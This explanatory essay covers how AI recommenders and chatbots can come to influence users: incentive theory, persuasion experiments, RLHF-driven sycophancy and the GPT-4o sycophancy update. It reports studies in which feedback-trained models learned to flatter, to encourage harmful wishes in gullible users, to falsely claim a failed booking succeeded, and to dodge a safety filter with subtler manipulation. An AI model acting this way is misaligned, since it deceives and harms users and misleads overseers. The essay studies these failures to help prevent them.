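The new score depends on the last row, which describes a case that never happens. In the system's records, every player who can use a mace also thinks the mace is better. Players may be buying the weapon they rank higher, or the cheaper one if they rank them equally, in which case the missing number is 5. Or they may be buying the weapon they can use, in which case it is 20. Both explanations fit every record and will fit any further records of the same kind. If the system adopts the second explanation, it will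 go on sending maces as if the designers had changed nothing.

The system still sends the mace even if it gives that explanation a low probability. At 10%, it expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 coins after a fight with a mace and 5 after a fight with a longsword.

Farquhar and colleagues, who credit the problem to Armstrong and Gorman, describe it in terms of mutual information. Two variables have mutual information if knowing one helps to predict the other. When the delicate state has mutual information with the score, a system may systematically influence that state even without an incentive to do so. The problem would not arise if the delicate state were unrelated to everything else the system affects, like the result of a coin flip next week. It can arise with a person's opinions, which are related to what she knows, what she reads and whom she talks to.

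Real records are messier than the table and will include some players who learn to use a mace without changing their ranking. But these players may be unusual. One might be an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on the artist's behavior.

The designers could try to fill in the missing row with an experiment, for instance by teaching randomly chosen players to use a mace in a tutorial that involves no defeat. This works only if the tutorial doesn't change the ranking. Such an experiment would be harder to design for a recommender, because the same article can inform readers about a protest and change their opinion of it.

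If players really do buy the weapon they can use, the system is no longer mistaken about what causes purchases. It then has an instrumental control incentive on their skills, which the designers left unprotected, and changing their skills also changes their ranking. Something similar could happen on a social media platform whose designers protect users' opinions but not the list of accounts they follow. Getting a user to follow partisan accounts may increase her later clicks and may also change her opinions.

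### Protecting more of the person

Everitt and colleagues accept that removing the incentive does not protect a variable from influence. The 2020 paper used the term "control incentive", which they later changed to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish control as a means to an end from control as a side effect. With this distinction, the game is not a counterexample to their theorem, because the inserted ranking doesn't depend on which opponent the system picks, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on the player's real ranking.

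That defends the theorem, but the players are no better off, because the system picks exactly the same opponents as one that has the incentive. Armstrong considers the problem more dangerous than the phrase "side effect" suggests, because the system may learn to behave as if it were manipulating the ranking on purpose. Carey makes a similar point about the Q-learner whose incentive disappears when someone redraws its diagram. The learner's influence on the next state counts as a side effect in the new diagram, but may still be finely tuned to its objective.

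A more practical response is to protect the proxy as well. If the designers score the system as if the player had both the ranking and the skills that follow a fight with a longsword, both opponents score 5. The records contain many players with that combination, so the system also relies less on guesswork.

But an opponent can affect purchases in other ways. One who takes all of a player's equipment forces the player to buy replacements, and a system that can no longer profit from maces may start choosing such opponents. The designers can then protect the player's possessions too. Each addition prevents one way of exploiting players, but it also makes the system worse at raising sales by acceptable means. If the designers protect everything, no choice of opponent affects the score, and they might as well pick opponents at random. The signaller that learned nothing in Sahbane and colleagues'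 second game was in this position.

The designers also have to know which variables to add. The game has one obvious proxy, but a reader's political opinions may show in her vocabulary, friendships, hours online and searches. A flexible learner could find a proxy that nobody thought to protect.

### Influence as a by-product

A system can also change people without relying on any proxy. In the invented table of clicks, polarising posts would get 40 clicks from a reader who was still moderate, fewer than the 50 that balanced posts get. If they would get 60 instead, a recommender with a path-specific objective would show them, because they would score higher even if the reader's opinions stayed the same. The posts would nevertheless make her partisan. Farquhar and colleagues call such effects "incentivized side-effects". Their example is a user who would be radicalised by the content that most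 interests someone with her present views.

Carey defines the impact incentive to cover these cases. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable *W* if every optimal policy π satisfies

$$E[\,\delta(W^{\pi},\,W^{\pi'})\,] > c$$

Here $W^{\pi}$ is the value of the variable when the agent follows π, and $W^{\pi'}$ is its value under a baseline policy π′, given the same background facts. The distance between the two values is measured by δ, and *c* is the amount of change the designers are willing to ignore. In the example, let the distance be 1 if the reader's opinions differ from those she would have had with balanced posts, and 0 otherwise. The only optimal policy makes her partisan, so the expected distance is 1, and the recommender has an impact incentive on her opinions for any *c* below 1.

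The definition applies whether or not the change helps the agent. It also depends on the baseline. If the designers took polarising posts as the baseline, the distance would be 0 and there would be no impact incentive, although the reader would end up just as partisan. The definition also requires every optimal policy to cause the change, so it doesn't cover ties. When the two opponents in the game tie, the system has no impact incentive relative to the longsword opponent, but it may still send maces half the time.

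As with the instrumental control incentive, one can check a diagram for possible impact incentives without knowing any numbers. Carey proves that a diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if the variable and some utility are both downstream of the decision. If the decision can't affect the variable, the variable is the same under every policy. If it can't affect any utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact relative to itself. To prove the converse, Carey again uses a model in which the variable and the utility copy the decision, so the optimal decision of 1 always changes the variable compared with a baseline of 0.

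| | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the agent's score depend on its influence on the variable? | Does every optimal policy change the variable relative to the baseline? |
| What the diagram must contain | A path from the decision through the variable to a utility | A path from the decision to the variable, and a path from the decision to a utility |
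| Possible under a path-specific objective? | No | Yes |

The last row holds because a path-specific objective removes only the link from the reader's real opinions to the score. Posts still affect both her opinions and the score. The designers could use the diagram to rule out an impact incentive only if posts couldn't affect opinions or the score didn't depend on posts, and neither is possible for a useful recommender. The criterion therefore flags almost any system that talks to people, and designers can find out how large the impact is only by measuring it.

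Farquhar and colleagues suggest using systems trained with path-specific objectives to study these side effects. If such a system still changes people in a simulation where the designers know the correct score, the change can't result from an instrumental control incentive.

### Paying the system to limit its impact

The designers can subtract from the score a penalty that grows with the distance δ. Carey notes that this penalty produces the smallest possible impact, by the chosen distance measure, for a given level of expected utility.

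Any penalty for changing the person has the drawback of giving the system an instrumental control incentive to hold that person's opinions near the baseline. Carey gives a case where designers might want this incentive. If politically motivated authors are drawing users into extremism, a recommender with a penalty has an incentive to suppress the authors' posts, while one with a path-specific objective does not.

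Penalizing each person's change also requires knowing what opinions that person would have had under the baseline, which nobody can observe. Carey points out that designers can avoid this problem by comparing whole populations. They randomly assign some users to the baseline policy, then measure how much the distribution of opinions differs between those users and the rest.

But this means the penalty doesn't detect changes that cancel out. Suppose that under the baseline, 50 of 100 readers are moderate and 50 are partisan. A recommender that turns 20 of the moderates partisan can avoid the penalty by turning 20 of the partisans moderate. The distribution still matches the baseline, but the recommender has changed 40 people, 20 of them only to hide its effect on the other 20.

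Another option is to restrict the system's choices without measuring opinions. Carey mentions quantilisation, which selects a policy that does well while staying statistically close to a trusted one. If the system shows nearly the same mix of posts as the trusted policy, it will have nearly the same effect on the distribution of opinions. Opinions don't enter the score, so the method gives the system no reason to keep them from changing. But a system this close to the trusted policy can't do much better than it, and will reproduce its side effects.

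### How far a conversation moves people

Side effects would matter less if people were stable. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a single harmful example can show that something is unstable, while proving stability is an open problem. They regard stability as an empirical question and a matter of degree. Recent experiments with chatbots provide some evidence, though they measured deliberate persuasion rather than side effects.

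Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100. Participants then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's ratings compared with the control group.

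| Persuader | Shift towards the position, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a person. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

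The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to the debaters' speed and length, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

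Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a political topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to everyday use. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.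 Everyone else used the chatbot without those instructions, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on a hypothetical vote for payments of $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, with a margin of error that includes zero.

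The effect was small partly because users seldom saw the argument. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject did come up, a median of 54 words per conversation were about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

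Limited exposure can't fully explain the small effect, however. After adjusting for people who never encountered the argument, Velez and colleagues still estimate an effect of only 0.068. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for it encountered the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

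The hidden persuasion's effect may have faded before it was measured, which would explain part of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the hidden persuasion in the 24 hours before the final survey, its effect was 0.099. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because it groups people by what they did during the experiment.

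The group with the biased chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it. If a platform changed its users gradually, as a side effect no one noticed, it might not face even this mild resistance.

### From deliberate persuasion to unintended drift

The experiment gives some support to the argument that unintended influence is smaller than intended influence, at least for brief remarks about a single policy. If a chatbot instructed to change a view hardly changes it in eight weeks, one without such instructions might be expected to change it even less.

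But neither experiment could have detected unintended drift from using a chatbot, because both control groups also talked to AI systems. If eight weeks with any chatbot made people more trusting of official statistics or less patient with their friends, the change would appear in every group of Velez and colleagues' experiment, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The researchers also measured views on the topic they were trying to influence, whereas unintended drift could affect any attitude or behavior.

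The amount of exposure may also differ. The hidden instructions affected a small share of conversations, but a side effect of how a chatbot has learned to talk could be present in all of them. Its tone, choice of examples and readiness to agree can affect conversations on any topic, not just economics.

Training could also favour persuasive behaviour without anyone intending it. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI systems to short, slow messages, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, and the persuasive effect fell too. A system rewarded for how much its users felt they had learned might therefore write long replies full of claims, and so push users towards whichever view those claims favoured. The reward would not necessarily favour true claims over false ones, because both were equally strongly associated with the feeling of having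 learned a lot. This would be an impact incentive as Carey defines it, though the experiment didn't train any system on those ratings.

To measure such drift, researchers need to compare people who use a system with people who don't, or who use a different one, and look for changes that nobody chose in advance. Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, in which even random recommendations changed users, shows only what follows from the rule it assumes about how people change. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X is more informative because it compared real users of an algorithmic feed with users of a chronological one. The shift it found in users' political views could include both side effects and deliberate influence, which the experiment can't separate.

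## Language models trained on human feedback

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In the first, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In the second, called supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to users' requests. In the third, people compare answers, and the developers train the model to write the kind that people prefer. The best-known form of this stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), already removes one way a chatbot could earn reward by changing its users.

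### From raters' choices to a score

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) represents the process of collecting comparisons as a causal diagram. A prompt leads to two answers. A rater, often paid, reads both and privately assigns each a value, and these values determine which answer the rater picks. The developers record the prompt, the answers and the pick, then fit a reward model, a separate network that learns to give higher scores to the answers raters pick.

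We can extend the diagram to the training that follows, in which the developers freeze the reward model and use it to score the chat model's answers. The answer is the decision and the score is the utility. The score depends on the prompt, the answer and the raters' past picks, which the answer comes too late to change. If a user later reads a similar answer and changes her mind, no arrow runs from her new opinion to the score. The diagram therefore admits no instrumental control incentive on the opinions of raters or users. Everitt and colleagues' frozen click model protected a recommender's users in the same way.

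Raters can still reward persuasion by picking an answer that convinces them of something false. The reward model then learns to score such answers highly, and the chat model learns to write them, even though it has nobody to persuade during training.

### Tastes that raters share

The reward model also passes on any preference that raters share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong.

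Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds, and 73% of the time (an invented figure) raters prefer an answer that agrees with her to one that corrects her. The standard formula for fitting a reward model sets the difference between two answers' scores equal to the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Here the difference is ln(73/27), or about 1, so the answer that agrees scores about 1 point higher.

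The chat model's training objective is this score minus a penalty for straying from the model it started as. The policy that does best is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer, *r* is its score, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the starting model agrees with the user 30% of the time and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 2.7, and the model ends up agreeing 54% of the time. If β is 2, it agrees 76% of the time. A starting model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to less than 3% when β is 1, so a model that is already confident of the facts has little room to get worse.

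Answers that agree with the user can win most comparisons with a correction and still get a lower average score. Suppose a correction is compared with ten different answers that agree with the user. It loses to nine of them 60% of the time, but it beats the tenth 99% of the time because that answer recommends something dangerous. The agreeing answers win 54% of the comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are about −0.1, because the tenth answer's large negative log-odds outweigh the small positive log-odds of the other nine. Mild optimisation would therefore make the model agree less.

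Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, then had a language model write 64 answers to each question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. The researchers also generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers, sycophancy rose on the questions where endorsing answers had the higher average score and fell on the rest.

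The preference may also depend on who does the rating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade how far answers in three public datasets validated the user's claims. The table shows how much more often raters preferred the more validating answer to the less validating one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Who chose between the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
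|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers asked to imagine they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the general preference for validation is weak, and often strongest where the user is right. The large figure for Chatbot Arena fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that raters who write their own prompts will favour agreement more, because they share the prompts' mistakes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe having people rate answers to their own prompts as confounding, since facts about the person affect both the question and the rating. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, including the topics and the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

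Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an automated grader favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed those values. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with instructions that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often.

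### Ratings from the users themselves

Developers can also train a chatbot on its users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a return visit. This feedback is free and reflects what keeps customers happy. It also makes the user the judge, which creates a causal path from the chatbot's answer through the user to the score. In a long conversation, an early message can raise the user's later ratings by changing what she believes or does. If the score includes engagement over several weeks, the path can run through lasting changes in her habits. A frozen reward model fitted to such ratings would not remove the path, because it would learn to predict the ratings of users whom earlier messages had already changed.

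Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out another difference between users and paid raters. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will compare its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But a user's messages reveal things about her, so the model can learn different tricks for different people.

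They tested this with other language models playing the users. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, they repeatedly collected the simulated users' positive and negative ratings of its conversations and trained it on those ratings. At first, every simulated user rewarded some kind of bad behaviour.

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
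|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs again | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Having tried it, which they then enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

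These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

Only some of these behaviors depend on changing the user. In the advice conversations, the model got more reward by persuading an undecided person to act, so it had an instrumental control incentive on that person's decision. In the booking conversations, it got more reward by giving the user a false belief. But the therapy users already wanted encouragement before the conversation began. Scoring the model by the preferences they had then would still reward it for encouraging them, so current-preference evaluation would not have stopped the encouragement.

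Williams and colleagues then gave each therapy user a short background description and had only a small share of users reward harmful encouragement. The descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when their descriptions differed from other users' in some way other than gullibility.

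### Fixes that backfired

One attempted fix was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up three quarters of the data, the therapy model remained about as harmful, though it scored better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem, since many of the manipulative models scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were gullible, there was no difference in scores.

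Another approach used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The filter missed this subtler behaviour, much as protecting one variable in the mobile game left the system free to exploit another.

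The experiment shows what a model can learn from bad feedback, but not how many real users give such feedback. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic because the users always enjoyed the harmful action. They also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, which would give a chatbot more time to influence a user, but the training was too unstable to show whether this made manipulation worse. For evidence from real people, they cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which RLHF taught models to mislead human raters about the answers to factual and coding questions.

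### The GPT-4o update

A few months later, on April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. User ratings contributed to this behavior. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and started restoring the previous version the next day.

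The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial individually but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. How much they contributed is uncertain, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with only the ratings removed.

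OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users. When a company chooses between models by such trials, a model can win because of how it has changed the people in its own trial, as on Krueger and colleagues' simulated platform. This can happen even when each model has learned from a frozen reward model.

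OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would heavily weight long-term satisfaction. That might well reduce flattery that users enjoy at first but later regret. But a longer horizon also gives a chatbot a stronger incentive to change its users, the problem that *MONA* addresses.

### Designs tried on language models

Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Sahbane and colleagues trained a language model with a path-specific objective. *MONA* trained a language model with its short-sighted objective, but its tasks had no human user whose preferences could change.

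A path-specific objective for a chatbot would require predicting how a user would rate the tenth message in a conversation if the first nine had not changed her beliefs. This is hard even to imagine when the tenth message answers a question that the ninth prompted.

Shapira and colleagues propose a simpler correction, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief:

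$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, A(x,y)$$

Here *A* is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. In the antibiotics example, setting λ to 1 cancels the advantage of agreeing, and the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as it did at the start. They prove that, with λ chosen correctly for each prompt, this penalty makes the smallest change to the trained model that stops sycophancy from increasing. They didn't train a model this way, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system generated several answers and kept the best.

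The correction resembles a path-specific objective in that it stops one feature of an answer from earning reward. It protects users only from that feature, so a chatbot could still earn reward by changing their minds about something else. The developers also need a program that reliably detects agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief with selectively chosen facts.

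### What a trained model ends up pursuing

In the antibiotics example, the corrected model still agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, even though agreeing no longer increases its reward. This tendency remains from earlier training because the objective also favors staying close to the starting model.

Much of the sycophancy in real models may be of this kind. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three small open models, using copies the developers had released from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In OLMo 3, one of the models, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions came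 later, during reinforcement learning with rewards meant to depend on checkable answers.

This doesn't rule out human feedback as a cause. Larger models that developers had trained on preferences wrote much of the text that these small models imitated, so the small models may have inherited the effects. One of the benchmarks is also hard to interpret because it counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such counts don't separate how strongly an objection pushes a model from how firmly the model held its answer, and that the later stages of training mostly change the firmness.

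An objective can also reward good and bad behaviour equally. Ward and colleagues describe a video recommender that gets a reward of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The recommender knows the user's taste, and she will watch any video that either matches it or is addictive, so showing her either kind is optimal. The objective doesn't determine which policy training will produce. That may depend on how the system behaved at the start and which videos it happened to try.

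A trained model may behave differently outside the situations it was trained on. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that context also affects sycophancy. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before her question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The experiment involved no training and no reward for agreeing, so the models must already have learned to respond to such descriptions this way.

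In experiments on Claude, Anthropic found that training on situations close to those in a test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Training that explained why some actions were better than others generalised more widely. If the same holds for influence on users, a developer who removes the incentive from one set of conversations and then tests the model on similar ones could wrongly conclude that the incentive is gone from other conversations too.

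It is also hard to tell what a model is pursuing from its written reasoning. When Williams and colleagues let their therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified encouraging a harmful wish as good for the user. They had not trained it on written reasoning, and they doubt such text reliably shows why a model acts as it does. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which is one reason the company's researchers are working on ways to monitor models' internal activity directly.

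Some fixes do generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents repeatedly measured their progress on public benchmarks, so to address influence that targets a few users, they would first need a benchmark that detects it. The benchmarks Williams and colleagues used did not detect it.

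## When every wording changes the decision

Even if training worked exactly as intended and the medical adviser pursued only the score its designers wrote, it would still have to choose a wording. 80% of patients choose the operation when it gives survival rates, and 55% do when it gives death rates. The adviser affects patients' satisfaction only through this choice, so a score that ignores that influence has little left to reward.

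Suppose the adviser can also predict how each patient will react. If nobody reacts in the opposite direction from the average, 55 patients in 100 choose the operation whichever wording they hear, and 20 choose the drug. The other 25 choose the operation after hearing survival rates and the drug after hearing death rates. The adviser knows who these 25 are, so its choice of wording determines their treatment.

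The table shows how the adviser behaves under each design, using some further invented figures.

| Design | Score for survival rates | Score for death rates | Wording the adviser uses | Patients who choose the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reported satisfaction) | 0.92 | 0.82 | Survival rates | 80% |
| Path-specific objective, with death rates as the default | 0.82 | 0.82 | Either | 55% or 80% |
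| Current-preference evaluation or uninfluenceable learning | 0.74 | 0.79 | Death rates | 55% |
| Decoupled approval, with patients as judges | 8 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 | Survival rates | 80% |
| Random choice of wording | – | – | Each half the time | 67.5% |

### The missing default

A path-specific objective compares the adviser's message with a default. In Carey's diagram of a redesigned recommender, the default is a set of "inert" posts that leave the user's preferences unchanged. The adviser has no inert message to use as a default, because every wording changes the person's decision.

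Saying nothing doesn't help, because patients would then decide from whatever they had already heard. That might be a surgeon's leaflet whose writer chose to give survival rates, or a neighbour's story about a death on the operating table.

Giving patients both the survival rate and the death rate works better. Suppose 72% choose the operation when the survival rate comes first and 66% when the death rate comes first. The wording then determines the treatment of 6 patients in 100 instead of 25, and a sensible hospital might be content with that improvement. But the adviser can still pick the order, and there is no more reason to treat 72% than 66% as the share who would choose the operation without any influence.

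The three baselines that Farquhar and colleagues suggest all have this difficulty. A policy baseline needs a trusted way to word the message. A state baseline needs a record of how patients usually decide, but those patients also decided after hearing some particular wording. A fixed baseline uses the patient's present state, but an undecided patient has no decision to hold fixed.

### When both wordings score the same

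Suppose the designers choose death rates as the default and treat the patient's decision as the delicate state. They then score each message the adviser might send by how satisfied patients would be if they made the same decisions as they do after hearing death rates. Death rates still score 0.82. Survival rates now also score 0.82, because the score ignores the 25 extra patients who choose the operation. If survival rates were the default, both wordings would score 0.92.

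The adviser can do this calculation easily because it foresees what each patient would decide after either wording. This gives it the cross-world quantity that no experiment can measure.

The score no longer rewards the adviser for steering patients, but it doesn't reward leaving them alone either, so any other term in the score, however small, can decide which wording the adviser uses. Suppose the designers add 0.01 for the shorter message, and survival rates take one fewer word to state. The adviser will give every patient survival rates, and 80% will choose the operation, as they did before the redesign. If death rates take fewer words, 55% will choose it. With no extra term, the result depends on accidents of training, such as which wording the adviser happened to favour at the start.

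The designers could break the tie by deducting points for every patient whose decision differs from the default. If the deduction were large enough, the adviser would always give death rates. But the designers could get the same result without a causal model by instructing the adviser to give death rates.

The score also stops rewarding useful advice. Suppose a patient with a clotting disorder would report a satisfaction of 0.2 after the operation and 0.6 after taking the drug. She doesn't know that the disorder matters, and will choose the operation unless the adviser warns her. The original adviser gains 0.4 by warning her. The path-specific objective holds her decision at the default, which is the operation, so the adviser scores 0.2 whether it warns her or not. If a shorter message adds 0.01 to its score, it will leave the warning out.

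Putting the warning into the default message makes this worse. The adviser then gets 0.6 for any message, because the score is calculated as if she had heard the warning and chosen the drug. The adviser still saves words by omitting the warning, so she has the operation, and her actual outcome is worth 0.2 rather than 0.6.

### Steering people towards what they already value

Current-preference evaluation gives the adviser a reason to warn her if she values the drug more for someone with her disorder. It doesn't protect the decision from the adviser's influence, and it scores the outcome by the values patients held before the conversation.

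Suppose patients valued the operation at 0.7 and the drug at 0.9 on average. Giving survival rates would then score 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74, and giving death rates would score 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.79, so the adviser gives death rates. It has no reason to change what patients value, but its wording still affects the score through the decision, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the decision.

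This steering leads more patients to the treatment they valued more, at least by the designers' measurements. But patients who on average value the drug more still choose the operation more often than not, even after hearing death rates. Perhaps many of them are acting against their own values, and steering serves them well. Or perhaps the designers measured those values badly, a possibility the score doesn't account for.

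The adviser also influences patients just as much when the difference in value is tiny. The gap between the two scores is 0.25 times the difference in value, or 0.05 here. If patients valued the operation at 0.80 and the drug at 0.81, the gap would be only 0.0025, but an adviser that maximises its score would still give death rates every time. A difference of 0.01 in a questionnaire would then decide the treatment of a quarter of the patients.

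Uninfluenceable learning only changes where the 0.7 and 0.9 come from. The adviser could not raise its score by asking slanted questions about what patients value, though some patients' answers depend on how anyone words the question. Once it had learned those values, it would still use them to choose a wording in the same way.

The designers could combine the two approaches by scoring outcomes with patients' earlier values and holding the decision at its default. Both wordings would then score 0.79, so they would tie again.

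### A judge who reads the same words

Under decoupled approval, patients still have to read the survival rates to rate them, and the survival-rate wording gets its extra point in the table because it reassures patients.

The judge could instead read both wordings side by side, knowing how patients react to each. Neither wording would then catch the judge unaware, but choosing between them would mean choosing a treatment for 25 patients in 100. A judge who believes in surgery will prefer survival rates, and one who distrusts it will prefer death rates. A judge who thinks patients should decide for themselves can only rate both wordings equally, which leaves the adviser as indifferent between them as the path-specific objective did.

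### Leaving the wording to chance

If no wording is neutral, the designers might toss a coin, but this makes a difference only if the coin decides which words the patient actually hears. If they use it only to set the baseline for a path-specific objective, the score is calculated as if 67.5% of patients choose the operation, halfway between 55% and 80%. Both wordings then score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.675 = 0.87, so the adviser is free to use either.

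In that case, 67.5% of patients choose the operation whether the adviser is rewarded for satisfaction, operations or short messages. The wording still decides the treatment of the same 25 patients in 100, half of whom have the operation. But nobody has chosen the wording for its result, so treatment doesn't shift towards whatever the score favours.

Choosing someone's treatment by coin toss is still uncomfortable. The tosses also work as a randomised trial, so after enough patients the designers could find out which treatment leaves these 25 more satisfied, and would then have a reason to stop using the coin.

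The coin flip also has to determine the whole message. Otherwise, when it lands on death rates, the adviser can still add that most people of the patient's age recover well. Somebody must also decide which messages to include. If the designers add a third wording that has the same effect as survival rates and give all three an equal chance, the share who choose the operation rises from 67.5% to about 72%.

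A related idea is to average the judgments of the people that different messages would produce. A comment on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, outlines this idea from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. The AI system predicts how the person would turn out after each action it could take, and takes an action only if these possible future selves approve of it on the whole. An extremely persuasive advertisement for a world full of paperclips would fail this test, because the one self who saw it would love the result but nearly all the others would hate it.

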